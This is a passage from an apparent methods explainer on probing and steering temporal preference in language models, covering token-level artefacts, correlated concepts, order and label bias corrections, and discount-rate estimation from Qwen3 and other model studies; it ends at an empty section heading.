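# Distinguishing semantic features from token-level artefacts in language model probing

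## The claim to be tested and the rival explanations

Probing is a way to find out what information a language model carries internally while it processes text. A researcher records the numbers the model computes for many passages, then trains a simple classifier to predict some property of each passage, such as its sentiment, from those numbers alone. The classifier may do well because the model represents that property, but it may also do well by relying on particular words, the layout of the prompts, or another property that happened to vary along with the one of interest.

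Temporal preference, meaning how differently an agent values outcomes depending on when they occur, illustrates the difficulty. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 a series of two-option questions. One asked whether innovation should aim for (A) "Products we can ship this quarter" or (B) "Technologies that matter in 20 years". The model answered (A). If it had answered (B), and had kept picking the far-off option in question after question, the reason might be that it gives distant outcomes a lot of weight. But it might instead favour the letter B, whichever option comes last, phrases with "years" in them, or anything that sounds visionary.

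Rios-Sialer and colleagues searched this small model for the components that produce its temporal choices, and tried to change those choices by altering the model's internals. In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) computed the average difference between the larger Qwen3-32B's activations for short-term and long-term answers, and added that difference to its activations as it ran.

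### Tokens, activations and directions

A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Qwen3-4B passes every token through 36 layers in turn, and at each layer it computes a vector of numbers for that token, called an activation. The running activation at each token position is the residual stream. Every layer takes it as input and adds its own output to it. In Qwen3-4B, each residual stream vector has 2,560 numbers, so a prompt of 100 tokens yields 3,600 such vectors, one for each token at each layer. Attention, one part of each layer, carries information from earlier positions to later ones, so the activation at the word "years" can contain some information from the whole sentence before it.

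An activation is, in effect, a point in a space of 2,560 dimensions. A direction is a fixed vector in that space, and the hope is that moving along it changes one property of what the model is processing. A linear probe looks for a direction along which two kinds of text come apart. For an activation h it computes a score

s = w·h + b

where w·h multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results. The vector w and the number b come from training on labelled examples. If s is positive the probe's verdict is "long-term", and if s is negative, "short-term". Mráz and Shenk also use a plainer recipe that needs no fitting of weights: take the mean activation for long-term answers, subtract the mean for short-term answers, and treat what remains as the direction.

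A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to activations while the model runs, in order to change its behaviour:

h → h + α·v

Here v has length one, and α sets how strong the steering is and whether it goes along v or against it. The same vector can serve as a probe and as a steering vector. This is convenient, but it makes it easy to mistake evidence that the vector separates the two kinds of answer for evidence that it is how the model represents time.

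### What a preference about time would be

Economists measure temporal preference with intertemporal choices, decisions between options that differ in both reward and delay. If an option pays a reward r after a delay t, its value to the agent is

V = λ(t)·r

where λ(t) is the weight that the agent gives to delay t. The agent takes whichever option has the higher V. In one of their prompts, Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered $20,000 in six months or $500,000 in ten years. The later sum is 25 times larger, so an agent who follows the formula will wait for it as long as λ(10 years) is more than one twenty-fifth of λ(6 months). For human beings, economists usually draw λ as a hyperbola that falls steeply at first and then flattens out. Whether the same curve fits a language model is, as Rios-Sialer and colleagues note, an open question.

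The question about innovation is much harder to interpret than the one about money because it doesn't state the rewards, r. Someone who picks the technologies may be patient, or may discount the future heavily but still think that a technology that matters is worth far more than a product that ships. A single choice therefore cannot distinguish a high λ from a high r.

There is a second notion close by, the time horizon, which is the future moment at which outcomes are to be judged. Add to the money question an instruction to get the greatest benefit within eight months, and only the $20,000 arrives in time. A very patient agent should then take it just as readily as an impatient one. So a model could keep track of the horizon without having any settled preference about waiting, and a probe that reads the horizon would not thereby have found the preference. (Mráz and Shenk use "temporal horizon"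 more broadly, for the whole contrast between short-term and long-term answers.)

### Four explanations of one result

Suppose, then, that a model keeps choosing the long-term option, or that a probe tells long-term answers from short-term ones almost without error. The explanation that researchers usually hope for is a temporal feature: a semantic feature whose meaning is time. An internal variable has to meet three conditions to count as a semantic feature:

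1. It follows the meaning: when the meaning changes, the variable changes, whatever words carry the meaning.
2. It stays put when only the wording changes.
3. The model uses it.

The result may instead come from words in the prompt. The long-term option in the innovation question contains "years", and the short-term one contains "quarter". With enough pairs like this, a probe can succeed by detecting vocabulary. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) makes the general point that probes can reach high scores by memorising word identities. To guard against this, Rios-Sialer and colleagues computed their steering vector only from questions without explicit time words.

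Deeper layers may still be sensitive to wording, so a good probe score late in the network doesn't necessarily reflect meaning. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes trained layer by layer to recover the input token did not show a steady shift from words to meaning. Sensitivity to wording may persist even where the token's identity is harder to recover. The shortcut also doesn't have to involve time words. The project page *What is temporal awareness?* describes a code-writing test for signs that a model plans ahead, in which a function's name and inputs predicted the outcome as well as the model's internals did.

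Answer labels, positions and formats can produce the same result regardless of content. A model that favours the letter B, or the last item in a list, may choose the 20-year technologies but would have chosen the quarterly products if they had been in the same place. Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe a model whose choice flips under such changes as "responding to surface form". A probe can inherit the problem from its training data. If most of the long-term answers are labelled (B), a classifier that tells A from B will appear to distinguish long-term from short-term answers. Results that come from particular words, labels, positions or formats are all token-level artefacts.

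Correlated concepts are another rival explanation, and they are harder to remove. Mráz and Shenk use a question about what comes first when a system fails. The short-term answer is "containing the spreading damage before it escalates", and the long-term answer is "redesigning the architecture to prevent recurrence". Neither contains a time word, but the short-term answer is also more urgent, local and reactive, while the long-term answer is more abstract and preventive. Mráz and Shenk say that such pairs tend to differ in these ways. A probe trained on them could therefore be detecting only urgency.

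Urgency meets all three conditions for a semantic feature: it follows meaning, it survives paraphrase, and a model may well use it to decide what to answer. But urgency is not time, so ruling out token-level artefacts does not prove that a model has a temporal feature. It shows at most that the model has some semantic feature, which could be urgency.

Telling a temporal feature from an abstraction feature requires examples that are abstract but near in time, such as "Rethink what this company is for by this afternoon", or concrete but remote, such as "Replace the roof tiles in 2050". Adding more examples in which time horizon and abstraction change together will not help. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about sentiment and topic, which no method can recover separately if they always change together in the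 data. A temporal feature should put the roof tiles on the long-term side, whereas an abstraction feature should put them on the short-term side.

The explanations predict different results when a researcher changes one factor and holds the others fixed. The predictions below are about which outcome the model favours, regardless of its letter or position.

| Explanation | Only the wording changes | Only the order changes | Only the labels or format change | Only the time changes | Only urgency or abstraction changes |
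|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal feature | No shift | No shift | No shift | Shift | No shift |
| Words such as "years" | Shift if the words go | No shift | No shift | No shift if the words stay | No shift if the words stay |
| Labels, positions or formats | No shift | Shift if the model favours a position or letter | Shift if the model favours a label or format | No shift | No shift |
| Correlated concept | No shift | No shift | No shift | No shift | Shift |

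Replacing "in 20 years" with "in two decades" changes the wording but keeps the time. A second test keeps the words "20 years" but moves the outcome to the present, as in "Technologies that took 20 years and matter today". If the model treats this option just as it treated the original, it is probably responding to the words and not to when the outcome occurs.

A temporal feature and a correlated concept give the same predictions for changes in wording, order and format. Passing every test of those three would therefore not show whether a study had found time or urgency, so a change of meaning needs two columns.

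Real experiments are less clear-cut than these predictions. A model that strongly favours an option may still choose it after the date changes, so a missing flip is weak evidence. It is better to measure a graded quantity, such as the probability the model gives each option. Changing only the wording is also hard. "In a year" and "in 365 days" name about the same delay, yet Mráz and Shenk preferred day counts where possible, reasoning that "in a year" has calendar associations of its own. More than one explanation can be true. One direction may partly represent time, partly urgency and partly the word "years", in which case it is more useful to ask how much each contributes.

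### Readable, used, steerable

Even when a researcher has the right concept, saying that a model has a feature for it may mean that the information can be read from the activations, that the model uses the information, or that changing it steers the model's behaviour. Each claim is stronger than the one before it, and each needs different evidence.

A successful probe supports the claim that information can be read from a model's activations. Joshi and colleagues give the example of refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. If a classifier predicts refusal from the activations at some layer, refusal is decodable there, but this does not show that the layer computes refusal, because some earlier concept could be driving both the activations and the behaviour. Mráz and Shenk likewise treat probe accuracy as evidence that the short-term/long-term contrast is linearly accessible, and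 make causal claims only from experiments in which they intervene.

A model can hold information that it does not use, partly because networks pick up some information incidentally. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), which tested neural networks much smaller than today's language models, probes recovered a property well above chance even in a dataset where it was random noise and so no help with the task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) mentions another source, information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) give the example of a rat in a maze whose brain encodes details of the wall texture in an easily readable form, although they are irrelevant to finding the food.

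Showing that the model uses a feature therefore requires intervening on the model. One method, activation patching, is to replace an activation in one run with the activation from another run and measure how the output changes. Rios-Sialer and colleagues did this with a pair of prompts that differed only in whether they included a sentence setting an eight-month deadline. Another method is to remove the probe's direction and test whether the model gets worse at the task.

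Researchers disagree about whether a model must use information in order to represent it. Baker and colleagues find that machine learning researchers often call any internal state a representation if it carries information about the input, and they regard stricter notions as suited to other purposes rather than more correct. The philosopher Harding does require use, and ties it to a particular task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this makes the notion less general, since a model then represents a property only relative to a given task. The stricter notion seems right for the present question, because the claim is about what makes the model choose, and information that plays no part in a choice cannot explain it. Tying use to a task is also a useful warning, since a model might use a temporal feature in questions about money but not in questions about innovation.

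The claim that "changing it steers behaviour" needs the most care, because "it" could mean the added vector or a variable the model itself computes with. If adding a vector makes a model choose later rewards, Joshi and colleagues would accept that the vector can control the behaviour under the tested conditions, but not that it corresponds to such a variable. The vector may mix several concepts, and adding it may change behaviour through a process the model never uses on its own. A steering experiment can therefore succeed without showing even that the model normally uses the information. Neither Qwen3 study makes the stronger claim that changing only the representation of time changes the choices. Rios-Sialer and colleagues allow that their vector may capture correlated features, and Mráz and Shenk allow that theirs may shift a broader style of short-term or long-term answering.

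Published work often blurs these claims. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as saying more than the method supported. Verbs such as "encodes" caused much of the problem, which they attribute more to the field's still-developing vocabulary than to unreliable findings.

The strength of the claim needed depends on its intended use. *What is temporal awareness?* proposes monitoring a model's internal time horizon as it works, to detect when it differs from the horizon stated in its output. This would not require steering the model, but the probe would have to track time horizon. A probe that had learned abstraction instead would raise false alarms whenever the model wrote abstract text, such as a mission statement.

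## Removing order and label bias from two-option questions

Researchers check a probe for temporal preference, or a steering vector meant to change that preference, against the choices a model makes. A bias toward a position or letter can carry over into both the probe and the vector, so it helps to measure the choices first, in a way that separates the model's preference for an outcome from its bias toward that outcome's position or letter.

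### Scoring a choice

The simplest method is to let the model write its answer and read off which option it chose. This parsed answer is what a user would see, but it doesn't show how strongly the model preferred that option. Parsing can also misidentify the choice. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) collected chat models' answers to survey questions and found that simple string matching identified the chosen option only 55% of the time, compared with 99% for a classifier they trained for this.

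A model's final answer sometimes contradicts the reasoning before it. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B, playing a person in treatment for heroin use, to choose between $14 today and $280 in 19 days. The model wrote "I would prefer $14 today", gave a reason, and ended with the answer "LATER". This response counts as patient if scored by its last word and impatient if scored by its reasoning.

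The log-probability of the answer label gives a finer measure. At the point where the model is about to write its letter, the researcher takes the probability of each label and computes the margin

m = log P(label of the long-term option) − log P(label of the short-term option)

A positive margin means that the model gives the long-term option's label a higher probability than the other label. At a margin of 2, the probability is about seven times as high.

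The main danger is measuring the probabilities of A and B at the wrong point in the response. Many studies use the first token, but a chat model may begin with "Sure" or a refusal, and then the odds of A against B at that token are a poor guide to the answer that follows. In one of the money questions that Rios-Sialer and colleagues examine closely, the response begins "I choose: a)", so the letter is not the first token.

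Wang and colleagues found that the first-token choice disagreed with the written answer on survey questions 66% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13% for the largest. Refusals explained much of this disagreement, but not all. When the instructions contained a sample answer of "C", C had the highest first-token score about 85% of the time for the largest model, while its written answers were spread more evenly. Newer models than these may do much better, but it takes little work to compare first-token choices with written answers on a sample of questions, and to check that the two labels together take up most of the probability.

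A researcher can also ignore the labels and score the text of the options. For their steering experiments, Rios-Sialer and colleagues computed the average log-probability per token of each option's text and subtracted one average from the other. Averaging can change which option scores higher. If a four-token option has a total log-probability of −6 and an eight-token option has a total of −8, the shorter option has the higher total, but the longer one has the higher average (−1 against −1.5). With either measure, a familiar phrase will score well whichever option the model would choose.

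Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* that text scoring usually lowered accuracy on knowledge tests. Preference questions have no right answer, so a similar loss would go unnoticed. The label margin, checked against the written answer, is the better choice for most purposes, and the corrections below assume its use.

### Separating preference from order

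To measure order bias, ask each question twice, with the long-term option first and then second. Call the two margins m1 and m2. Suppose that the model has a preference p for the long-term option, and that standing first adds a fixed bonus o to whichever option is there. The bonus helps the long-term option in one prompt and hurts it in the other:

m1 = p + o

m2 = p − o

Adding the two equations removes the bonus, and subtracting them removes the preference:

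p = (m1 + m2)/2

o = (m1 − m2)/2

If the margin for the long-term option is m1 = +2 when it is listed first and m2 = −1 when it is listed second, the preference is 0.5 and the order bias is 1.5. The model picks the long-term option only when the margin is positive, so here it always picks whichever option is listed first. It favours the long-term option by odds of about 1.65 to 1, but someone who pools the answers will see 50% long-term choices and may well conclude that the model is indifferent.

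Averaging the margins is better than averaging the probabilities. Probabilities change less near 0 and 100%, so a fixed bonus to the margin moves them by different amounts depending on where they start. If the two labels share all the probability, margins of +2 and −1 correspond to an 88% and a 27% chance of the long-term option. Those probabilities average 57%, while the corrected margin of 0.5 corresponds to 62%.

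Pooling a model's choices over both orders can hide a strong preference. *AI-AI Bias* (2024), which tested whether language models favour text written by other language models, gives the example of a model that picks the first item 80% of the time regardless of content. In the remaining 20% of cases, it picks the machine-written text nine times out of ten. Over both orders, the model picks the machine-written text 58% of the time (half of 80, plus nine tenths of 20), so a preference that could be as high as 90% looks slight.

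On the additive account, a choice flips when the options are swapped if the order bias is larger than the preference. A model can therefore have a real preference even if its choice flips, and a stable choice doesn't rule out a large order bias, since the preference may be larger.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) instead interprets flips as indifference, arguing that a model that always answers "A" has learned to express it this way when the question forces a choice. As evidence, it reports that models of a language model's preferences fit better when they average over both orders, which turns "always A" into a 50–50 answer. This explains near-ties reasonably well and agrees with the equations, in which order decides the answer when p is close to zero. But it doesn't show that every flip means indifference. In the example above, p is 0.5, and a record of choices alone could not distinguish that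 from zero.

The equations also assume that being listed first helps both options equally, which two margins cannot test. If it instead adds 2 to the long-term option but only 1 to the short-term option, perhaps because a large sum makes a stronger impression when it comes first, a model with no preference would give m1 = +2 and m2 = −1. These are the same margins as before, so the correction would give a preference of 0.5 that doesn't exist. Repeating the two orders cannot distinguish this case from a real preference. A small estimated preference is therefore weak evidence when the order bias is large.

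### Swapping the labels as well

In most two-option questions the first option is also option A. The order bias computed above then mixes two things, a liking for the first position and a liking for the letter A. To separate them, the researcher needs prompts in which (B) comes before (A), which gives four cells. Let l be the bonus for carrying the letter A. The numbers below extend the same example:

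| Long-term option | Margin | Made up of |
|---|---|---|
| First, labelled A | +2 | p + o + l |
| First, labelled B | +1 | p + o − l |
| Second, labelled A | 0 | p − o + l |
| Second, labelled B | −1 | p − o − l |

The preference is 0.5, the average of all four margins. The order bias is 1, half the difference between the average of the two "first" cells and the average of the two "second" cells. The label bias is 0.5, half the difference between the averages of the "A" and "B" cells. The bias of 1.5 in the two-cell version was the sum of the order and label biases.

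The four cells also allow a partial check on whether the bonuses add up. If they do, the two cells with the letters in their usual order must have the same total as the two cells with the letters reversed. Here both totals are 1. If the totals differ, the model's apparent preference depends on the layout, and the researcher should report the two layouts separately because an average would hide the difference.

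Some difference is to be expected, because a list that runs B, A is unusual. When Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters in this way, the accuracy of GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 67.2% to 63.9%. The check covers only the interaction between order and label. It would miss a bias towards the first option that is stronger for one outcome than for the other.

### The 960-prompt investment test

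Rios-Sialer and colleagues ran a large test of this kind on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and 29 other models. Each prompt was a version of the money question, a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000) in ten years, with one of nine deadlines or none. The eight framings varied who was deciding (an individual, a household head or a committee), how the model should explain itself, and whether the prompt stressed long-term thinking or trade-offs. With two orders and two label styles, there were 960 prompts per model, and every response was readable.

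With a deadline of one, two or five years, only the $20,000 arrives in time, so there is a right answer. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 picked the undeliverable option about half the time:

| Deadline | Long-term choices | Same choice in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 92% |
| 1 month | 34% | 31% |
| 3 months | 8% | 83% |
| 6 months | 0% | 100% |
| 1 year | 47% | 6% |
| 2 years | 50% | 0% |
| 5 years | 53% | 6% |
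| 10, 20 and 50 years | 100% | 100% |

The right-hand column shows that the model was answering by position at deadlines of one to five years, although the middle column alone suggests it was unsure. Each deadline had 48 pairs of prompts that differed only in the order of the options. The model changed its choice in all 48 pairs at two years, and in 45 pairs at both one year and five years. Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe this as essentially picking whatever appears first. Even if order effects express indifference, as *Utility Engineering* proposes, the model would be indifferent between an investment that pays out in time and one that does not.

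Without a deadline, the model chose the long-term option 92% of the time when it was listed second and 100% when it was listed first. This is good evidence that the model defaults to the long-term option in this question, and it contradicts the paper's remark elsewhere that the model falls back on position when there is no deadline. But parsed answers cannot show whether order bias was absent or just too weak to overturn a strong preference. The paper's proposed division of behaviour into three ranges (correct below six months, positional from one to five years, correct from ten years on) also does not account for the one-month deadline, where neither investment pays out in time and the model changed its choice with the order in most pairs.

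Changing the labels from a/b to x/y had a negligible effect, but none of the 960 combinations swaps the letters within a pair. The first option was therefore always labelled "a" or "x", so the effect that Rios-Sialer and colleagues attribute to position is o + l in the terms used above. A bias toward the letter "a" in particular is an unlikely cause, since the effect was just as strong with "x", but a bias toward whichever label comes earlier in the alphabet would produce the same data.

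The paper's figures allow for little effect from framing, although it reports that framing added a moderate further spread between one and five years and pushed the model towards opposite choices. At two years, every pair had one long-term and one short-term answer, so long-term answers must have made up exactly 50% under every framing. At one year and at five years, only three of the 48 pairs had matching answers. The size of the reward made almost no difference.

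The original Qwen3-4B, run without its reasoning mode, chose the undeliverable option 82% of the time at two years and 92% at five. At five years, it chose the same option in both orders for 83% of pairs. Correcting for order would not fix this error, because it mostly persists when the options are swapped.

With a deadline, Anthropic's Claude models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3 picked the deliverable option 95–100% of the time. With no deadline, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the long-term option 100% of the time when it was listed second and 23% when it was listed first. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 94% and 17%. Pooling the two orders hides this bias and makes the models appear to have mild long-term preferences of 62% and 55%. Order bias can also vary with the presence of a deadline, so measuring it once per model is not enough. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507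 favoured the first option under deadlines and showed almost no order bias without them, while these two Claude models favoured the second option only when there was no deadline.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues discount the Claude models' success under deadlines because, they argue, the models follow a crude rule, "under ten years, choose short-term". But the larger sum always arrived in exactly ten years, so this rule gives the correct answer. Distinguishing use of the rule from reasoning about delivery would require prompts with different payment dates.

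### What research on multiple-choice tests adds

Researchers first studied these biases in knowledge tests, where they are easy to see because each question has a right answer. Zheng and colleagues tested 20 models on three benchmarks. In one experiment, they moved every correct answer to the same letter. LLaMA-30B scored 53.1% on the original MMLU, 68.2% when the correct answer was always A, and 41.2% when it was always D.

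To find the cause, they tried removing the letters and, separately, shuffling them so that any letter could appear in any position. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy varied with the letter of the correct answer, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points across letters. Shuffling reduced this only to 5.1, while removing the letters reduced it to 1.0. They concluded that the models mainly favoured certain letters and that position had a weaker, less regular influence. However, LLaMA-30B kept a pronounced bias without the letters, and the bias of two Llama 2 models grew slightly on two of the benchmarks.

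Their correction, PriDe, treats the probability a model gives to a letter as proportional to the product of two factors, a prior probability for that letter and a probability that depends on the option's content. The logarithms of these factors add, as p and o do above. PriDe rotates the options through all the letters on a small share of the questions (e.g. 5%), averages the log-probability of each letter to get the prior, and divides the answer probabilities on the remaining questions by that prior. For two options with A always first, the log-odds of the prior are (m1 − m2)/2, which is the order bias again. If PriDe estimates this at 1.5, a new question with the long-term option second and a margin of −1 gets a corrected margin of +0.5 from a single prompt.

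This saves many prompts, but it gives every question the same correction. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Park and Lee, 2026) shows the drawback. Park and Lee tested 41 open-weight models on 12 benchmarks and split overall bias into a flip rate (the share of questions whose answer changes with the order) and a positional skew (how unevenly the answers to those questions are spread across the letters). Overall bias is exactly the product of the two. Suppose a model, asked two-option questions in both orders, picks the first option 60% of the time. It may flip on a fifth of the questions, always picking the first option, or it may flip on three fifths, favouring the first option in two thirds of those and the second in the other third.

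PriDe reduced the skew but barely changed the flip rate. Multiplying each option's probabilities under an order and its reverse, which is equivalent to averaging log-probabilities as in the formula for p, removed about a third of the flips. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points, but the share of questions that a model got wrong in every order rose by 6.2 points. With only two options, combining both orders gives one answer per question, so no flips can remain. The stability of the corrected answers is therefore not evidence that they are right or that they reflect a preference.

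Ok and colleagues also found that flips cluster on questions where the model's top two options are close in probability, as the additive account predicts. Preference questions may be especially prone to flips, since both options are often acceptable.

Newer and larger models tend to show less position bias on knowledge tests, but not consistently. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the correct MMLU answer through all four positions and measured the gap between each model's best and worst accuracy. When models answered directly, the gap was 15.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 7.8 for Qwen3-32B and 3.6 for GPT-5.2, but 12.1 for the far larger Qwen3-235B. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised DeepSeek-V3.2's gap from 1.6 to 10.1 points.

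With an instruction to reason step by step, every gap in English was about 5 points or less. Most gaps shrank, but DeepSeek-V3.2's grew from 1.6 to 3.4 and GPT-5.2's was still 3.6. GPT-5.2's gap was 8.1 when the prompt also included worked examples of such reasoning, and 20.8 in Chinese with the instruction alone. DeepSeek-V3.2 showed almost no bias with its extended reasoning mode on. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites earlier findings that step-by-step reasoning does not eliminate the bias, which is consistent with these results. Researchers who want to patch or steer a small model that answers directly, as in the Qwen3-4B study, are working in conditions where the bias tends to be large.

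### Why randomising the order is not enough

Many studies show each question once, with the options in random order, which works fairly well for an average over a dataset. Each margin is p + o or p − o with equal chance, so the o terms mostly cancel over many questions. With an order bias of 1.5 and 100 questions, the typical error added to the average margin is only 0.15. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that accuracy from one run on a dataset with roughly balanced answer positions came very close to the average of four runs that put the correct answer in each position in turn.

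Individual questions don't get this benefit. Each margin is still off by 1.5, and a single answer doesn't show in which direction. If the true preference is smaller than 1.5, the coin toss that set the order also decided the choice. Correcting individual questions requires asking each one in both orders. According to *GYROval*, permuting the options is the only workable remedy for hosted models that return text without probabilities. Repeated sampling can recover an approximate margin for such models. Zheng and colleagues drew 100 answers per prompt from GPT-3.5 Turbo to do this.

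Contaminated questions do the most harm when they become training data. Suppose a researcher shows Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 each investment question once, with the options in random order and a two-year deadline, and labels the activations by the model's choice. About half the labels will be "long-term", so the dataset will look balanced. But nearly every "long-term" label will come from a prompt in which the long-term option came first, so a probe could predict the labels almost perfectly by detecting the order of the options.

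## Checking that the choices express a temporal preference

Once a researcher has averaged out order and label bias, a choice shows which of two outcomes the model ranks higher in that prompt, but not whether the ranking comes from a preference about time. Suppose a model takes $75 in 61 days over $55 today. That choice may reflect patience, or the model may pick the larger number whatever the delay. Taking the $55 may reflect impatience or the risk that the later payment won't arrive. An agent that gives the $75 a 70% chance of arriving expects $52.50 from waiting, so it should take the $55 even if it doesn't discount the future.

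The choice also does not show how close the decision was. A model that would wait for $56 and a model that needs at least $74 both take the $75. A large log-probability margin suggests that the model did not find the options close, but two models with the same margin may need very different sums to change their answers. To express the strength of a preference in dollars or days, a researcher has to find the point of indifference, where the model values both options equally.

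Some control questions can help rule out the simplest alternative explanations. Offering $55 today or $75 today tests whether the model prefers more money, and offering $55 today or $55 in 61 days tests whether it prefers money sooner. Stating that both payments are guaranteed reduces the role of risk. A model can fail even these simple questions. In one of the tests that Rios-Sialer and colleagues ran, Qwen3-8B was playing a heroin patient and chose to wait 117 days for the same $54 it could have had at once. Its stated reason was that the delay might help with impulse control.

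### From choices to a discount rate

Hyperbolic discounting gives the weight λ a definite form. An amount A that arrives after D days is worth

V = A/(1 + kD)

where k is the discount rate. A higher k means steeper discounting, and a reward loses half its value after 1/k days. If a model is indifferent between $55 now and $75 in 61 days, then

55 = 75/(1 + 61k)

so 1 + 61k = 75/55 ≈ 1.364, and k ≈ 0.364/61 ≈ 0.0060. At this rate, money loses half its value in about five and a half months. A model that simply chooses the $75 reveals only that its k is below 0.0060, if it follows the formula at all. More questions, with other amounts, narrow the range.

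One point of indifference cannot show whether the formula is right. Under exponential discounting, value falls by the same proportion in every period, and an exponential curve can pass through the same point. The two curves come apart at longer delays. This is how much each requires before an agent will give up $55 today:

| Delay | Hyperbolic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 61 days | $75 | $75 |
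| 122 days | $95 | $102 |
| 183 days | $115 | $139 |
| 366 days | $175 | $354 |

To tell them apart, researchers vary both the amount and the delay. *Utility Engineering* describes a grid of choices between $1,000 now and $500 to $30,000 in 1 to 60 months. At each delay, a fitted curve gives the amount at which the model is equally likely to choose either option. For GPT-4o, a hyperbola fit these amounts closely, but an exponential did not. Across models, the hyperbolic fit's error fell as MMLU scores rose (correlation of −0.58). The paper also reports that exponential fits worsen with scale, but that correlation was only 0.09.

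This analysis leaves out models whose answers did not produce a consistent discount curve, so the trend describes only the models that did. The hyperbolic shape also doesn't support the paper's conclusion that larger models give considerable weight to the future. The shape shows how discounting slows as the delay grows, while k sets how steep it is, and a hyperbola with a large k leaves distant rewards almost worthless.

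A grid can also test the assumption that value is proportional to the amount. If it is, multiplying both sums by ten should leave every choice unchanged. If a model fails this test, no single k describes its choices, though it may be copying a human pattern, since people usually discount large sums less steeply than small ones. Mráz and Shenk also varied reward size and delay to estimate the indifference points that they later tried to shift by steering.

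### The Kirby questionnaire and a second method

Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave several models the Kirby questionnaire, a psychological test with 27 choices between a sum today and a larger sum later. A model's score is the discount rate k that agrees with the most answers, and its consistency is the share of answers that agree with that k.

| Respondent | k | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 89% |
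| Qwen3-4B as a heroin patient | 0.0041 | 85% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 93% |
| Qwen3-8B as a heroin patient | 0.0025 | 89% |
| Gemini | 0.0016 | 93% |
| Claude | 0.0016 | 93% |
| Human controls | 0.013 | 96% |
| Human heroin patients | 0.025 | 94% |

Every model had a discount rate k below 0.005, between one-eighth and one-third of the human controls' rate. At Qwen3-4B's rate, $75 in 61 days is worth about $65 today, so the model should choose it over $55 today. At the human controls' rate, it is worth about $42, so a typical person should take the $55. The heroin persona multiplied k by about 1.6 in both Qwen models, while real patients' k was about twice that of controls.

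These results look like a coherent and very patient preference, although the answers to 27 fixed items can only place k somewhere between the indifference points of neighbouring items. This probably explains why three different models have exactly the same estimate.

The second method removes this limit. Rios-Sialer and colleagues kept each item's immediate sum and delay, ran a binary search over the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate one, until the answer flipped, and computed k from the flip point. Qwen3-4B flipped on 26 of the 27 items, with a median k of 0.018 and a mean of 0.076. The median is about seven times the questionnaire estimate and higher than the human controls' 0.013. The estimate therefore depends on the method, which undermines the paper's headline claim that models discount the future less steeply than humans. It doesn't show that the model is less patient than people,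 because the human figures come from the questionnaire alone.

The spread of flip points across items matters more. A model with one discount rate would flip at the same k each time, but Qwen3-4B's flip points reached 0.657. Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that the models lack a stable preference function. They also cite cases where changing the amount by a single dollar reversed the choice. This is weaker evidence, because any agent that answers deterministically will flip within a dollar of its indifference point. The amount at which it flips can still be informative. When playing a heroin patient and reasoning step by step, Qwen3-4B turned down $924 in 160 days for $47 today and then accepted $925, although it had argued for the immediate money both times.

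Step-by-step reasoning, or chain of thought, had opposite effects in the two Qwen models. With it, Qwen3-4B flipped on only 10 items, and on 3 when answering as a heroin patient, because it often took the immediate sum however large the later one was. For example, it chose $31 today over $620 in a week. By the hyperbolic formula, this choice implies that money loses half its value when delayed by less than nine hours. When the later sum was $85, the model's reasoning mentioned inflation.

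In Qwen3-8B, chain of thought raised the number of items with a flip point from 8 to 12 without a persona, and from 9 to 13 with the heroin persona. With that persona, the model chose to wait on 22 of the 27 original items, and its explanations were that delaying gratification would support its recovery. The increase in patience seems mostly limited to the persona, since the median k without one fell only from 0.057 to 0.046. All these medians exclude items where the search found no flip point, so they omit the most extreme answers, such as the refusal of $620.

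### How far an instruction moves the preference

If a model's discount rate depends on the role it is playing, a plain instruction might change it too. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh et al., 2025) tested this in 12 models. Each model received a numbered list of eight choices between small sums at different dates, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks, and had to return the number of the first one where it would switch to the later payment. The paper used that number to compute a discount factor, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps when delayed.

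They then told each model to be "future-oriented" or "present-oriented" and compared the resulting discount factors. The list could register a difference of at most 0.33, from 0.62 to 0.95. Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini, both of which reason before answering, came close to that maximum. GPT-4o discounted the future more when told to be future-oriented. Grok-3 and Gemma returned the same answer in every trial, while Llama 3.1 8B gave scattered answers to the same question.

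The question format is a simpler explanation than a firm preference for an answer that stays the same. The model has to work through eight choices, find where its choice switches, and write only a number. With no room to reason, it may fail at this whatever it prefers. A sequence of separate two-option questions would be a fairer test.

A large shift in the discount factor when a model is told to be future-oriented doesn't show which discount factor is the model's own, because following the instruction requires only an understanding of what "future-oriented" means. DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini also gave patient answers when told to act as an AI agent. The models may only have been giving the answers expected of an AI, although Mazyaki and colleagues take the result to mean that they have internalised a future orientation. Studies that report a discount rate should therefore include the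 system prompt, and preferably the rates measured under a few other prompts.

### Four tests of consistency

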